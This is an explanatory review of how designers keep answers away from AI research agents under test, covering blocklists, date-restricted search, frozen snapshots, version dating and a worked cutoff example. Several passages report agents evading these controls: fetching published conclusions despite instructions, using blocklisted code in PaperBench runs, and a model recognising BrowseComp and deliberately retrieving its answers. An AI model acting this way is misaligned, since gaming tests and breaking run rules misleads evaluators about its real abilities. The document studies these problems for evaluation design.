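# Frozen literature snapshots and date-restricted search in tests of AI research agents

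## Why research agents need the literature, and why it can give the answer away

A research agent is a language model that works through a research task in many steps, using tools such as search and code execution. The model requests a search or runs a program, receives the output as new input, and repeats this until it submits an answer. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) similarly defines AI agents in general as language models connected to tools and run in a loop.

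To measure how well such an agent does research, test designers need questions whose answers they already know, and they usually take these from published studies. They hide a study from the agent, ask the agent the study's question, and compare the agent's result with the published one. The hidden study is called the target paper, and a set of such tasks with fixed scoring rules is called a benchmark.

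*BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) contains 25 tasks of this kind, built from biomedical papers. One concerns the link between blood magnesium and depression in NHANES, a public health survey of the US population. The published odds ratio is 0.92 per standard deviation of magnesium (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.03). The interval includes 1, the value that means no difference, so the correct answer is "no association". The agent gets the question but no data, so it has to find and download the survey files, analyse them and report its numbers in a fixed format. Depending on the task, it passes if its main estimate falls inside the paper's confidence interval, or if its result matches the direction and statistical significance of the finding.

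The answer can also be a proof or a medical conclusion. In *PACE* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents must reconstruct the proofs of 51 published results in applied mathematics. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026), agents must give the conclusions of systematic reviews, which are papers that weigh the available studies on one medical question.

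In all these tasks the agent has reason to read earlier work, and the target paper is part of the same literature. Test designers therefore limit what the agent can read by blocking pages, filtering search results by date, or replacing the web with a stored collection of papers.

### What the reading is for

Li and colleagues kept search in their benchmark because agents need variable definitions, the conventions of earlier studies, and codebooks, which explain what each column of a dataset holds. In the magnesium task, for example, the agent has to decide which questionnaire score counts as depression. Earlier papers report the cutoffs other researchers used. An agent that uses a different cutoff may get a different odds ratio even if its arithmetic is correct.

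Reading also supplies methods and baselines, which are the existing methods that a new one has to beat. *AppliedScientist* (2026) includes instructions for an agent that reviews machine-learning papers, and they are a fair list of what a researcher looks up: the technique, prior work on it, other approaches to the same problem, the best results so far on each benchmark, and recent improvements to each baseline. (They also tell the agent to cite only work that predates the paper's submission.) Earlier papers also record failures, which can help a researcher avoid repeating them. In the runs that Gusev and Bernal Neira describe, the agents took both their problems and their techniques from the papers they had collected, so literature they could not reach contributed nothing.

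Research agents also need the literature to check whether an idea is new. In *pAI/MSc* (2026), a system for research in machine-learning theory, the literature agent starts by assuming that the central claim is already known and looks for evidence of this. If it finds the claim, or an equivalent one, the system must reformulate its contribution or show that the old result does not cover it. The developers say this check is needed because automated research often confidently produces work that somebody has already done.

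*The Denario project* (2025) has a literature module for the same job. One agent queries Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and another compares the idea with the titles and abstracts that come back. If several rounds turn up nothing relevant, the idea counts as new. In a test with a restricted library, if the restriction removes the paper where the idea first appeared, the agent finds nothing and an old idea counts as new. Gusev and Bernal Neira make the general point that "new" only means that nobody found the result in the literature they could reach at the time.

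An agent working on the magnesium task might search for "serum magnesium depression NHANES". One result might be an earlier study of another mineral in the same survey, with a useful explanation of how to weight the sample. The next might be the target paper, with the odds ratio in its abstract. Both match the query for the same reason, so ranking by relevance doesn't separate them. The target paper will probably rank higher, because the test designers wrote the question from it.

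Leakage is any route by which the answer, or information from after the date set for the task, reaches the agent. Search-time contamination occurs when a search during the test returns the benchmark's questions or answers. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) attributes part of the agents' strong scores to answers on the web, and Jung and colleagues saw agents fetch the published conclusion "even when instructed not to". Removing search altogether is a poor remedy, since Miao and colleagues found that even the abstracts of earlier papers helped their agent complete proofs.

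### Four arrangements

Test designers have four main ways of controlling what an agent reads. They run from the loosest control to the tightest.

The loosest setup is open search with blocked pages. The agent uses the ordinary web, but its tools won't return pages whose address, title or identifier is on a blocklist. Anything the designers didn't think to list stays available. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this for a slightly different task, in which the agent receives the target paper and has to rebuild its experiments, so the blocklists cover the original authors' code and any replications online. *PaperBench* enforces them by checking the agent's logs afterwards.

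Date-restricted search also uses a live source, but the tools should return only documents from before a cutoff date set for the task. The designers no longer need to know where the answer is, only when it appeared. *AstaBench* (2025) uses a single cutoff, 1 June 2025, for its keyword and snippet search tools. *INSPIRE* (2026), a test of literature search, uses a separate cutoff for each task, three months before the paper the task comes from.

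A frozen snapshot is a stored collection of documents that does not change between test runs. This mainly helps with comparison, because two agents tested a year apart search the same papers. A snapshot can still contain the answer, since a collection used for many tasks will include papers too recent for some of them. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), which tests how well agents find the papers that inspired a piece of research, therefore also limits searches of its stored collection by date. For each query, the search tool excludes everything published after the paper the query comes from.

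The most restrictive arrangement is a curated paper set, a small frozen collection chosen for one task, often from the target paper's own reference list. This changes the task, because the agent no longer has to find the papers. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a similar setup, in which people select one baseline paper and give the agent its text and code. The developers did this to imitate a student's early research under a mentor, not to prevent leakage.

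Designers often combine these methods. Li and colleagues add a blocklist of the target paper's identifiers to their date filter. Jung and colleagues use reviews from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews in medicine. Their search filter removes results from Cochrane's web addresses, results whose titles contain "cochrane" or the title of a Cochrane review, and anything published after the review being tested.

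### Two errors

Any of these arrangements can admit a document that reveals the answer. It can also withhold an earlier document that a real researcher would have used. Each error has a simple rate:

- Leak rate = answer-revealing documents that the agent can reach ÷ all answer-revealing documents in the source.
- Withholding rate = useful earlier documents that the agent cannot reach ÷ all earlier documents that a real researcher would have used.

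In an invented example, a search engine covers 20 documents that reveal the answer to a task and 50 earlier documents that a researcher would have used. The designers set the cutoff date to the day the target paper appeared in a journal, then tighten their date filter twice.

| Filter | Revealing documents admitted (of 20) | Leak rate | Useful documents withheld (of 50) | Withholding rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
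| Drop results dated on or after the cutoff date | 4 | 20% | 3 | 6% |
| Also drop results without a full date | 2 | 10% | 9 | 18% |
| Also drop results from the six months before the cutoff date | 1 | 5% | 16 | 32% |

At the first setting, the four leaks are two undated web pages, a preprint of the target paper, posted online four months before the journal published it, and an old web page to which somebody later added the result. Even this setting removes three useful papers, because the search engine lists them under the date of a later reprint. The second setting also removes the undated pages and six old papers for which the engine has only a year. The third also removes the preprint and seven recent papers. The updated web page passes all three settings because it still has its old date.

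These percentages should not be traded one for one. A leak rate of 5% does not mean that 5% of the score is suspect, because a single revealing document can give the agent the answer if the agent opens it. Losing one useful paper may matter very little, or a great deal if it is the only one that explains the dataset. Leaks also tend to raise the score and missing papers tend to lower it, so a believable score is no evidence that both errors are small.

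Jung and colleagues checked their filter by hand on 150 outputs from the logs of their search and browsing tools, half of which it had filtered and half of which it had let through. They report a precision of 0.933 and a recall of 0.972, which work out to 70 outputs rightly filtered, 5 harmless outputs filtered by mistake, and 2 leaks missed. The filter therefore missed 2 of the 72 leaks in the sample, or about 3%. The rate could be higher or lower in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the even split and it does not reflect how often the filter acts. The filter caught every copy of the reviews themselves but missed indirect leaks, such as news coverage of a review.

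The 5 harmless outputs are weaker evidence of the withholding rate, because a researcher would not necessarily have used every harmless page. Some loss is still likely, because the browsing tool filters any content that contains the word "cochrane", including a clinical trial report that merely cites an old Cochrane review. Jung and colleagues accept that their filter may sometimes remove legitimate material, but they consider missed leaks more serious.

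Calculating a withholding rate properly requires a record of what a real researcher used, and the closest thing to that is the target paper's reference list. *INSPIRE* uses the reference lists of 476 computer science papers. It gives the agent a research problem with the solution removed, then credits its search results for earlier papers that the target paper cites. The same lists could show how many of those papers a given filter hides.

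A reference list is still only a rough record of what a writer has read, since people read papers they never cite and some cite more than others. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) compares two papers written by agents with human researchers' papers on the same questions. The human papers cited 69 and 52 works, while the agents' papers cited 36 and 16. A low withholding rate also does not mean that the agent will find the papers that are available. The best agent in *INSPIRE* scored 0.284 on a measure of its top ten results, where a perfect ranking scores 1.

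Some documents are useful background but also give away part of the answer. Cochrane updates its reviews, and an earlier version may already contain part of the conclusion that the agent has to reach. Jung and colleagues point out that human experts also build on the earlier version when they update a review. A filter that admits this version leaks part of the answer, but removing it deprives the agent of something a real researcher would have had. For a task like this, no filter can reduce both the rate of leaks and the rate of lost background to zero.

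### Two cutoffs

The task's cutoff date limits what the search tools may return. It is easy to confuse with the model's knowledge cutoff, which is the date its developer reports as the end of its training data.

Li and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model with a reported knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, on papers that first appeared between July and September 2026. In a hypothetical case, one of those papers appeared on 15 August, and the task uses that day as its cutoff date.

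| When a document became public | Could it be in the training data? | May the search tools return it? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 April 2026 (knowledge cutoff) | Yes | Yes |
| From 1 May to 14 August 2026 | No, going by the developer's date | Yes |
| From 15 August 2026 (cutoff date) | No, going by the developer's date | No |

The middle row covers the period for which search is the agent's only source. For the same task, the length of this period depends on the model. The eight models that Li and colleagues tested have reported knowledge cutoffs from September 2025 (Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B) to June 2026 (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5). For a paper from mid-August 2026, search has to supply more than ten months of literature to Qwen and about two months or less to Claude. Withholding the same paper can therefore hurt one model more than another.

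With an older target paper, the search cutoff can fall before the model's training cutoff. The papers in *PaperBench* come from a 2024 conference. If GPT-6 Astra were given a question from one of them with a search cutoff in mid-2024, the search tools would withhold almost two years of later work that the model may have seen in training, possibly including the target paper. Restricting search cannot remove what the model learned in training, and *FIRE-Bench* (2026) cautions that a publication date is an imperfect guide to what a model saw in training.

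## Open web search with blocked pages

In open web search, the search tool usually enforces a blocklist by dropping any result whose web address contains an entry on the list. The tool that opens pages needs the same check, because an agent can also reach a blocked page through a link on another page.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 4.6 includes the full blocklist that Anthropic used for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions. Ten of the 27 entries block whole sites, such as Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and AI models, and Course Hero, where students share study material. Two more, "last-exam" and "hle-exam", block any address that contains either fragment of the benchmark's name. The other 15 block single documents, including research papers, blog posts, a forum thread, a post on X and news articles. The benchmark's own paper takes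 up three entries because its abstract, PDF and web versions have different addresses.

In addition to the blocklist, Anthropic uses a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to read every transcript and flag runs that seem to have found an answer on a page about the benchmark. People then review the flagged runs and mark confirmed cases as incorrect. Later in February 2026, an improved version of this check found three more cases, and the score fell from 53.1% to 53.0%.

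### Checking the logs after the run

A blocklist in the search tool doesn't close an agent's other routes to the internet. In PaperBench the agent has a browser, a command line and Python, so it could download the original authors' code without running a search. Starace and colleagues also wanted the benchmark to work with any agent software, so they wrote the blocklist into the rules of the test and checked for violations afterwards.

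Each of the 20 papers has its own list of web addresses. A simple program searches the agent's logs for these addresses and saves each match with a few lines of surrounding text. A person then decides whether the agent used the page, because an address can appear in a log for harmless reasons, such as being in search results that the agent ignored.

Starace and colleagues found 10 violations in 646 runs, or about 1.5%, and set the score of each to zero. Gemini 2.0 Flash accounted for six (about a tenth of its runs), DeepSeek-R1 for three and GPT-4o for one. Six of the ten violations involved the same two papers on reinforcement learning. All these models are now old, so the rate is a poor guide to what current agents would do.

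A score of zero is a penalty for breaking the rule, not an estimate of what the agent would have achieved without the forbidden code. The distinction made little difference here because the three models' average scores were between 3% and 6%.

### How often search finds the answers

A monitor like PaperBench's can find only pages that somebody has already listed. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) instead recorded every source their agents retrieved to measure how often search-time contamination occurs.

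The researchers tested agents on three question-answering benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). These are not research tasks, but their answers are also on the web. The agents were three products from Perplexity, an AI search company whose interface let the researchers block chosen sites.

The detector counted a question as contaminated if the address of any retrieved source contained both "huggingface" and a fragment of the benchmark's name. This crude test can flag uncontaminated questions, because the fragment for Humanity's Last Exam is "hle", which also occurs in "athlete". It probably misses more contaminated questions than it wrongly flags, because it doesn't detect answers on other sites or in Hugging Face copies with unrelated names.

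| Agent | Humanity's Last Exam | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.36% | 1.20% | 2.34% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.44% | 1.11% | 1.90% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.36% | 0.99% | 4.15% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Pro was over 10 percentage points more accurate on the contaminated questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research was about 20 points more accurate. The contaminated questions may have been easier, which could explain these gaps even if the leaks didn't help. Han and colleagues therefore reran the same contaminated questions with all of Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%, a drop that question difficulty can't explain.

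The effect on a whole benchmark is much smaller. A fall of 15 percentage points on 3.4% of the questions would lower the overall score by about half a point. Han and colleagues argue that this still matters on Humanity's Last Exam, where leading models' scores can be very close. Their example is OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which were 2.2 points apart.

Hugging Face was probably not the only source of contamination. When the researchers limited search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA also fell below those with unrestricted search. If the date filter worked, later pages had contributed to the original scores, perhaps through copies or discussions of the questions. GPQA scores barely changed under any restriction or with search turned off, so the agents apparently didn't need the web for most of those questions.

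### Metadata, context and answers

A match on an address doesn't show that the agent saw an answer, because the agent may never have opened the page, or the page may have held the questions without the answers. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* therefore uses a different detector for each of three types of contamination.

Benchmark metadata leakage occurs when search results include an address that points to the benchmark or to a site known for hosting exam questions. The detector compares addresses with a list of patterns, much as a blocklist does.

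Question-context leakage occurs when a page contains the wording of the question, or the passage the question came from, but not the answer. The detector measures overlap by finding the longest unbroken run of text that the page and the question share, then dividing its length by the question's length. If a page repeats 300 characters of a 400-character question without a break, the overlap is 0.75.

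Explicit answer leakage occurs when a page contains both the question and its answer. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, compares the page with the question and the correct answer, and flags a leak only if the page repeats long stretches of the question word for word and also gives the answer. A similar practice question about a patient of a different age doesn't count. On 160 questions labeled by humans, this detector caught 83% of the explicit leaks and raised no false alarms.

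The main test ran Tongyi Deep Research, an Alibaba agent whose full search record is available, on six medical benchmarks. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts and show the share of questions with at least one leak of each type.

| Benchmark | Questions | Metadata | Question context | Explicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74.5% | 14.3% | 24.3% |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 29.8% | 2.9% | 7.7% |
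| Medbullets | 298 | 31.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 31.5% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (biology and chemistry) | 149 | 48.3% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 40.6% | under 0.1% | 0.9% |

Metadata leakage is by far the most common type but the weakest evidence, because the detector's patterns include general words such as "quiz", "question" and "test", which can easily appear in the addresses of harmless pages. MedMCQA has the most explicit leaks, probably because its questions come from Indian medical entrance exams and circulate on many exam-preparation sites.

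Only explicit answers clearly helped the agent. A survival model estimated how each event changed the chance that the agent would reach a correct answer at the next step. Finding an explicit answer multiplied this chance by 2.2 to 8.9, depending on the benchmark, and the effect was statistically significant on five of the six benchmarks. Metadata leakage was associated with a lower chance on five of the six, possibly because the agent searches longer on hard questions and so has more opportunities to come across a suspicious address.

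The headline result is that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, on questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the gap between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.83%, or 37 correct) and on the 77 without metadata leakage (20.78%, or 16 correct). The two groups contain different questions, so the gap may partly reflect difficulty. The agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions. If it had got all three wrong without those answers, its score would have been 34 out of 149, about 2 points lower. The 4% figure is therefore probably too high an estimate of how much the detected answers raised the score.

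On MedMCQA, the same subtraction gives an inflation of almost −3 points, even though the agent found explicit answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Comparing contaminated questions with clean ones does not reliably measure inflation in either direction.

### When the agent did not need the leak

An agent can retrieve a leaked answer to a question it would have answered correctly anyway, either from its training or by working it out from legitimate sources.

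*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* reports that Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. The agent scored 99% with search and 97% without it. Since it missed only three questions without search, at most three of its correct answers can have depended on a leak, apart from random variation between runs. Marking all 60 contaminated answers wrong would have lowered its score from 99% to at most 40%.

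Blocking a leaking source and rerunning the question directly tests whether the agent needed the leak. Anthropic did this in March 2026 for BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that require an agent to search the web. It was checking the score of a setup in which one copy of Claude Opus 4.6 delegates the searching to other copies. An improved check flagged 11 solutions that had reached the answer in an unintended way. Anthropic added the leaking sources to its blocklist and reran those 11 problems, and 8 were still correct. The other three lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, the score would have fallen to about 85.9%.

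Eleven problems are too few to estimate a general rate. A rerun blocks only the pages on the updated blocklist, so some of the 8 could have depended on another leak that nobody noticed.

Rerunning also takes more work, and Anthropic didn't always do it. For Claude Opus 4.6's best single-agent score, it marked three flagged answers wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the smaller model Claude Sonnet 4.6, it did the same with nine answers, which lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%. The models might have gotten some of these answers right without the leak, so the corrected scores may be too low.

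### What a blocklist misses

A blocklist filters pages by web address, which reveals little about what is on the page. It therefore misses any source the designers haven't found, even one that states the answer outright.

For the magnesium and depression task described earlier, the designers could block the journal's page and the preprint, but an agent might still find the result elsewhere. The full text might be on a university website, at an address that contains neither the title nor the identifier. A news report could summarise the finding as "no link between magnesium and depression". A follow-up paper might mention the result in its introduction, and a later review that pools several studies could include the odds ratio and its confidence interval in a table. News coverage got past Jung and colleagues' filter in this way.

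Limiting access to the original dataset doesn't stop people from sharing copies. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA both require users to request access on Hugging Face, but Han and colleagues found open copies that other people had uploaded. Some uploaders had removed the canary string, distinctive text that dataset owners include so that AI developers can recognise the data and keep it out of training.

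Han and colleagues recommend several layers of filtering, including a search of every retrieved page for the exact text of the test questions. This catches copies of a benchmark on any site. It would help less in a research task, because news reports and follow-up papers describe the finding in different words and are unlikely to contain the benchmark's question.

Searching only scholarly sources avoids sites that host benchmarks, but it doesn't prevent leaks either if the questions came from those sources. Valyu Deep Research, another agent tested in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, appears to search mainly curated sources such as PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. It had no detected leaks on 100 MedQA questions. On 100 questions from PubMedQA, which takes its questions from PubMed abstracts, the researchers found leaks in 65 according to the paper's appendix (the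 main text gives 78%).

Some leaks also happen because the agent deliberately looks for the answers. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* reports that the model has recognised the benchmark and recovered its answers, so designers can't assume that an obscure page is safe because an agent is unlikely to find it by chance.

A blocklist also becomes less effective over time. People write about a new benchmark, copy its questions and publish logs of agents' attempts, while a target paper collects news coverage and citations in the months after it appears. Anthropic had to extend its BrowseComp blocklist only a month after publishing the original score. An agent tested later can find more leaks if the list is unchanged, or takes a stricter test if designers have kept updating it, so scores from different months are hard to compare unless the designers report the date of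 each run and the version of the list.

### What it leaves available

The main advantage of a blocklist is that the agent keeps access to most of the real web. In the magnesium task, it could still reach the survey data, the codebooks and the earlier studies. It could also use pages with no publication date, such as software documentation, which a strict date filter might remove.

In experiments by Han and colleagues, Sonar Deep Research scored roughly three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam with search as without it, and blocking all of Hugging Face removed only a small part of this gain. Some of the remaining gain may come from leaks on other sites, so it may overstate how much search legitimately helps.

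How much useful material an agent loses depends on how broad the blocklist entries are. Blocking all of Hugging Face is reasonable for a set of exam questions, but it would severely limit many machine-learning projects, which need the models and datasets stored there. In PaperBench, Starace and colleagues tell developers to give agents Hugging Face credentials to download datasets. Their blocklists instead target the code repositories and replications for each paper. Agents can still get the materials they need, but the designers have to search for copies paper by paper.

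## Choosing the cutoff date and the document versions it admits

Unlike a blocklist, a cutoff date depends only on the earliest page that gives the answer away. The rule for what the agent may read is short:

A document version d is allowed only if public(d) < T.

In ResearchProofBench, a set of proof tasks by Miao and colleagues, an agent may read version d of a document only if public(d) < T, where public(d) is the moment that version became available to the public and T is the task's cutoff. A version released exactly at the cutoff is excluded. Because the rule applies to each version separately, an agent may be allowed to read the first version of a preprint but not a later revision.

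### The first public answer

A paper can appear as a preprint, then on a journal's website, then in a printed issue. The cutoff has to be based on the earliest date anyone could read the answer, which is usually the preprint's. Miao and colleagues use the earliest date they can document, or an earlier one to be cautious. They don't move the cutoff to a later date when the target paper is revised, because the original version had already revealed the answer.

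The answer can also come out before the preprint does, in a talk, a press release or a post on social media. Designers have to decide how much a document must reveal to justify an earlier cutoff. A post that only states the question or announces that work is under way shouldn't move the cutoff. A partial result is harder to judge. In the magnesium task, a talk that reported "no association" without any figures would have revealed the correct answer.

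### Dates, times and time zones

The rule compares two moments, but most documents have only a date. If the target paper appeared on 14 December, another paper with that date may have come out a few hours before or after it.

When a date has no time attached, the usual solution is to withhold documents from that whole day. Miao and colleagues set a cutoff that has only a date to 00:00 UTC, the start of that day. *Investor's Last Exam* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on investment research, makes a document that has only a date available to the agent after that day has ended.

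Even these conventions don't settle how to treat a document dated the day before the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 00:00 on 14 December and a document is dated 13 December. The software may store the end of that day as 23:59 on the 13th, which admits the document, or as 00:00 on the 14th, which the strict comparison excludes. Two teams that want identical libraries have to code this the same way, though one day of literature rarely matters much.

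A date without a time zone is also ambiguous. OpenAI's *Virtual Event*, the listing for an online research talk, has 22 February 2024 in its web address and 1:00 a.m. GMT on 23 February on the page. Both are correct, because it was still 5 p.m. on 22 February in California, where OpenAI is based. A document dated 13 December could have come out as late as noon UTC on 14 December, when the 13th ends in the westernmost time zone. Jiang and colleagues therefore store each timestamp with its time zone and precision.

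Some records have only a year. A cautious designer treats "2023" as 31 December 2023, so a cutoff earlier that month would exclude every such record, including papers published in January. Designers can recover some of these records by finding a more precise date elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues have language models infer missing dates and check them against each other, and exclude a document only if this produces no reliable date. This gives the agent more to read, but a document whose inferred date is too early may leak the answer.

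### Which version to return

Suppose researchers posted a preprint in March and revised it in June and again the following January. For a December cutoff, the agent should get the June version. The March version also predates the cutoff, but a researcher working in December would have read the June text, with any errors from March corrected. The January version might cite the target paper and summarise its result in the introduction. Both Miao and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues therefore return the latest version from before the cutoff.

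The point at which the search tool picks the version also matters. Jiang and colleagues pick it before they match the query against the text. A tool that searched today's text and then swapped in the older version could leak information. If the January abstract contained a new term taken from the target paper, a search for that term would return the preprint even though the June abstract didn't contain it. The agent would see only the June text, but it could learn from the search results which old preprint turned out to be relevant.

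All this depends on someone having kept the old versions. Preprint servers usually do, but when an ordinary web page is edited, the earlier text often can't be recovered.

### Why filtering a database by date doesn't restore it

Scholarly databases mostly keep only the current record for each paper, which changes as publishers correct abstracts and dates, indexers add topic labels, and citation counts grow. A filter set to June 2025 selects papers dated up to June 2025 but returns their current records.

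Citation counts are the most obvious problem. A paper that was a month old at the cutoff might have had no citations then and 2,000 today. If the search tool displays today's count or ranks by it, the agent learns which of hundreds of recent papers researchers later found important, information nobody had at the cutoff.

Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, measured such changes in PubMed. His company, Loxyn, has a program that reads the database as of a chosen date and ranks the twenty biomedical topics it predicts will grow fastest. To make the ranking repeatable, he froze a copy of PubMed's 39,994,988 records on 18 August 2026. On 7 October he downloaded the update files published through 6 October, which contained 2,518,536 record versions. Of these, 1,301,505 replaced records in the frozen copy (about 3.3% of its total) and 1,217,031 were new. The updates also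 deleted 2,326 records.

These changes probably built up over much longer than the seven weeks between the two dates. PubMed had 152,290 records for June 2026, so 1.2 million new records are about eight months' worth. Gracia had copied PubMed's annual edition, and the updates probably go back to when that edition came out.

Gracia then reran the program on the updated database, with the same settings and cutoff of 30 June 2025. The program chose the same twenty topics, but eight of them were in different positions. The pool of topics it chose from had also grown by two. He attributes the differences to revised records and to records that arrived late.

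The result is mildly reassuring about the list's content but less so about its order, which can matter because a research agent may open only the first few results of a search. But the test used one list from one program whose design Loxyn keeps secret, so it is a poor guide to how far an ordinary search engine's results would shift. It also compared two states of the database from 2026, and either could differ more from PubMed as it stood on 30 June 2025 than they differ from each other.

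Some of the individual changes that Gracia found would affect a date filter directly:

- The publication date that his program uses moved in 18,474 of the revised records, or about 1.4%. If a date moves across the cutoff, the paper enters or leaves the library even though the designers changed nothing.
- Three months after the end of June 2025, PubMed held 97.9% of the records it now has for that month. The other 2.1% came later still, so a filter applied today admits June papers that a researcher couldn't have found in PubMed that summer.
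- Many records have both a print date and an electronic date, which can be months apart. The frozen copy even contained papers dated 2027, because journals had put them online before the printed issue. A filter that uses the print date would withhold papers that people could already read.

Topic labels can leak information as well. PubMed's indexers tag papers with terms from a controlled vocabulary and sometimes add new terms to old papers. Gracia found a term created in 2019 on articles from 2006. It appeared on 931 records that the indexers had finished before 2018. An agent with a 2017 cutoff could search for this term and find papers already grouped under a topic that did not yet have its own label. Some pre-2020 papers also received the label "COVID-19" from a separate set of automatic labels, partly because the papers mentioned the 2003 SARS epidemic or used the word "pandemic".

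Designers can avoid some of this by hiding citation counts and labels from the agent and leaving them out of the ranking. To reproduce the rest, they need a copy of the database made at the time. Gracia plans to keep one for each future ranking, but it is too late to make one for June 2025.

### A worked example

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one, because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. They trained strong models on answers produced by weaker ones, mistakes included, and the strong models consistently did better than their supervisors. When a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, using a training method that encouraged confident predictions, GPT-4 performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

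If benchmark designers test an agent on a question and use a paper as the target, they first need to establish when the answer became public.

The preprint server arXiv lists a single version of the paper, submitted on 14 December 2023 at 23:07:33 UTC. The preprint became public there somewhat later, because arXiv checks papers and announces them in batches.

The result was already on other pages by then. OpenAI's own announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), has the same date but no time. SiliconANGLE's news report, *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models* (2023), is timestamped 17:48 EDT on 14 December. The "EDT" is probably a mistake, since US Eastern summer time doesn't apply in December. The time is 21:48 UTC if the label is taken literally, or 22:48 UTC if the clock showed standard time. Either way, the report was online before the researchers submitted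 the preprint, so a cutoff set to the exact submission time would have let it in.

Burns had also presented the work a few days earlier, at a workshop in New Orleans. The transcript of his talk, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, covers the experiment, the main result and the training method. In it, Burns says that a supervisor with about 60% accuracy produced a strong model with over 80%, and that the paper will come out "later this week".

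The date of the talk is uncertain. The event page, *New Orleans Alignment Workshop*, lists the talk under 9 December but gives the workshop dates as 10 and 11 December. Tan (2024), in *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023*, gives the same workshop dates, so the 9th is probably an error. Her post of 6 February 2024 points readers to the recordings, so they were online by then, but neither page shows when they first appeared.

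The earliest public document found is therefore from 14 December, and a cutoff of 00:00 UTC on that day would be defensible. But any of the 149 participants could have written about the talk online before then. A safer cutoff is 00:00 UTC on 9 December 2023, which was 6 p.m. on 8 December in New Orleans. It falls before the talk, whichever of the possible dates is correct, and excludes only five more days of literature.

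With the cutoff set, the designers can decide on individual documents.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* cites a benchmark by Roger and colleagues for detecting when an AI system has tampered with measurements. The reference list dates the benchmark paper only to 2023, so the cautious reading would treat its date as 31 December and exclude it. But arXiv identifiers begin with the year and month of submission, and this paper's identifier shows that it was submitted in August 2023. The agent may therefore read the latest version posted before 9 December.

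In the For Our Posterity blog post *Weak-to-strong generalization*, a co-author announces the paper by Burns and colleagues. The post now describes the paper as an "oral at ICML", a talk at a machine-learning conference. That talk was in 2024, after the original announcement, so somebody has apparently edited the post since. The agent can't have any version of it, because it announces the result. A post from before the cutoff would be harder to deal with. For example, somebody might write a forum post about noisy training labels in October 2023, then add a paragraph about Burns's result in January 2024. The post would still show its October date and pass a simple filter. The designers could give the agent an archived copy from before the cutoff. If there isn't one, they should withhold the post.

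OpenAI released the code with the paper on 14 December, so the cutoff excludes it. Designers shouldn't rely on the dates inside a code repository to decide when code became public. The date on each saved change normally comes from the programmer's own computer, and programmers often work in private before a release, so a change dated November 2023 would not show that outsiders could read the code that month.

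The agent can't read two 2025 papers that discuss weak-to-strong generalization, because both came out more than a year after the cutoff. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves that, under certain assumptions, a strong model can outperform its weak teacher. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* has a survey-style background section on the topic, but it would have been a poor guide because it describes a weak model learning from a stronger source, the reverse of what Burns and colleagues studied.

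Designers can use the text of an undated page to decide whether to exclude it. Aligned's blog post *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* refers to "our latest paper" and explains its main idea. This shows that the paper already existed when the post was written, so the designers can exclude the post without knowing its exact date.

### What a safety margin costs

If the designers still worry about an earlier mention that nobody has found, they could move the cutoff back by a few months, as *INSPIRE* does, or by a year to be safe.

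The table shows how different margins would affect three kinds of background material that the target paper draws on. GPT-4, the strongest model in the experiments, came out in March 2023.

| Margin | Cutoff | Older work on noisy labels (2014 and 2017) | Documentation of GPT-4 (March 2023) | Measurement-tampering benchmark (August 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 December 2023 | Available | Available | Available |
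| Three months | 9 September 2023 | Available | Available | Available |
| Six months | 9 June 2023 | Available | Available | Withheld |
| One year | 9 December 2022 | Available | Withheld | Withheld |

With a one-year margin, the agent would have to plan experiments on GPT-4 without reading anything about it. The designers could describe the model in the task instructions, but they would then be choosing part of the agent's background reading. They could also rewrite the task for 2022 models, but that would be a different study, and its results might not match the published ones.

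The one-year margin removes no known leak that the cutoff of 9 December doesn't already remove. It protects only against an undiscovered mention from the previous year, which is unlikely because OpenAI formed the project's team only in mid-2023. A long margin makes more sense when the designers know less. If they had only the conference version of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, dated 2024, they would need a margin of several months just to reach the preprint's date. But looking up the preprint takes a few minutes and doesn't take any literature away from the agent.

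## Date filters in general search engines

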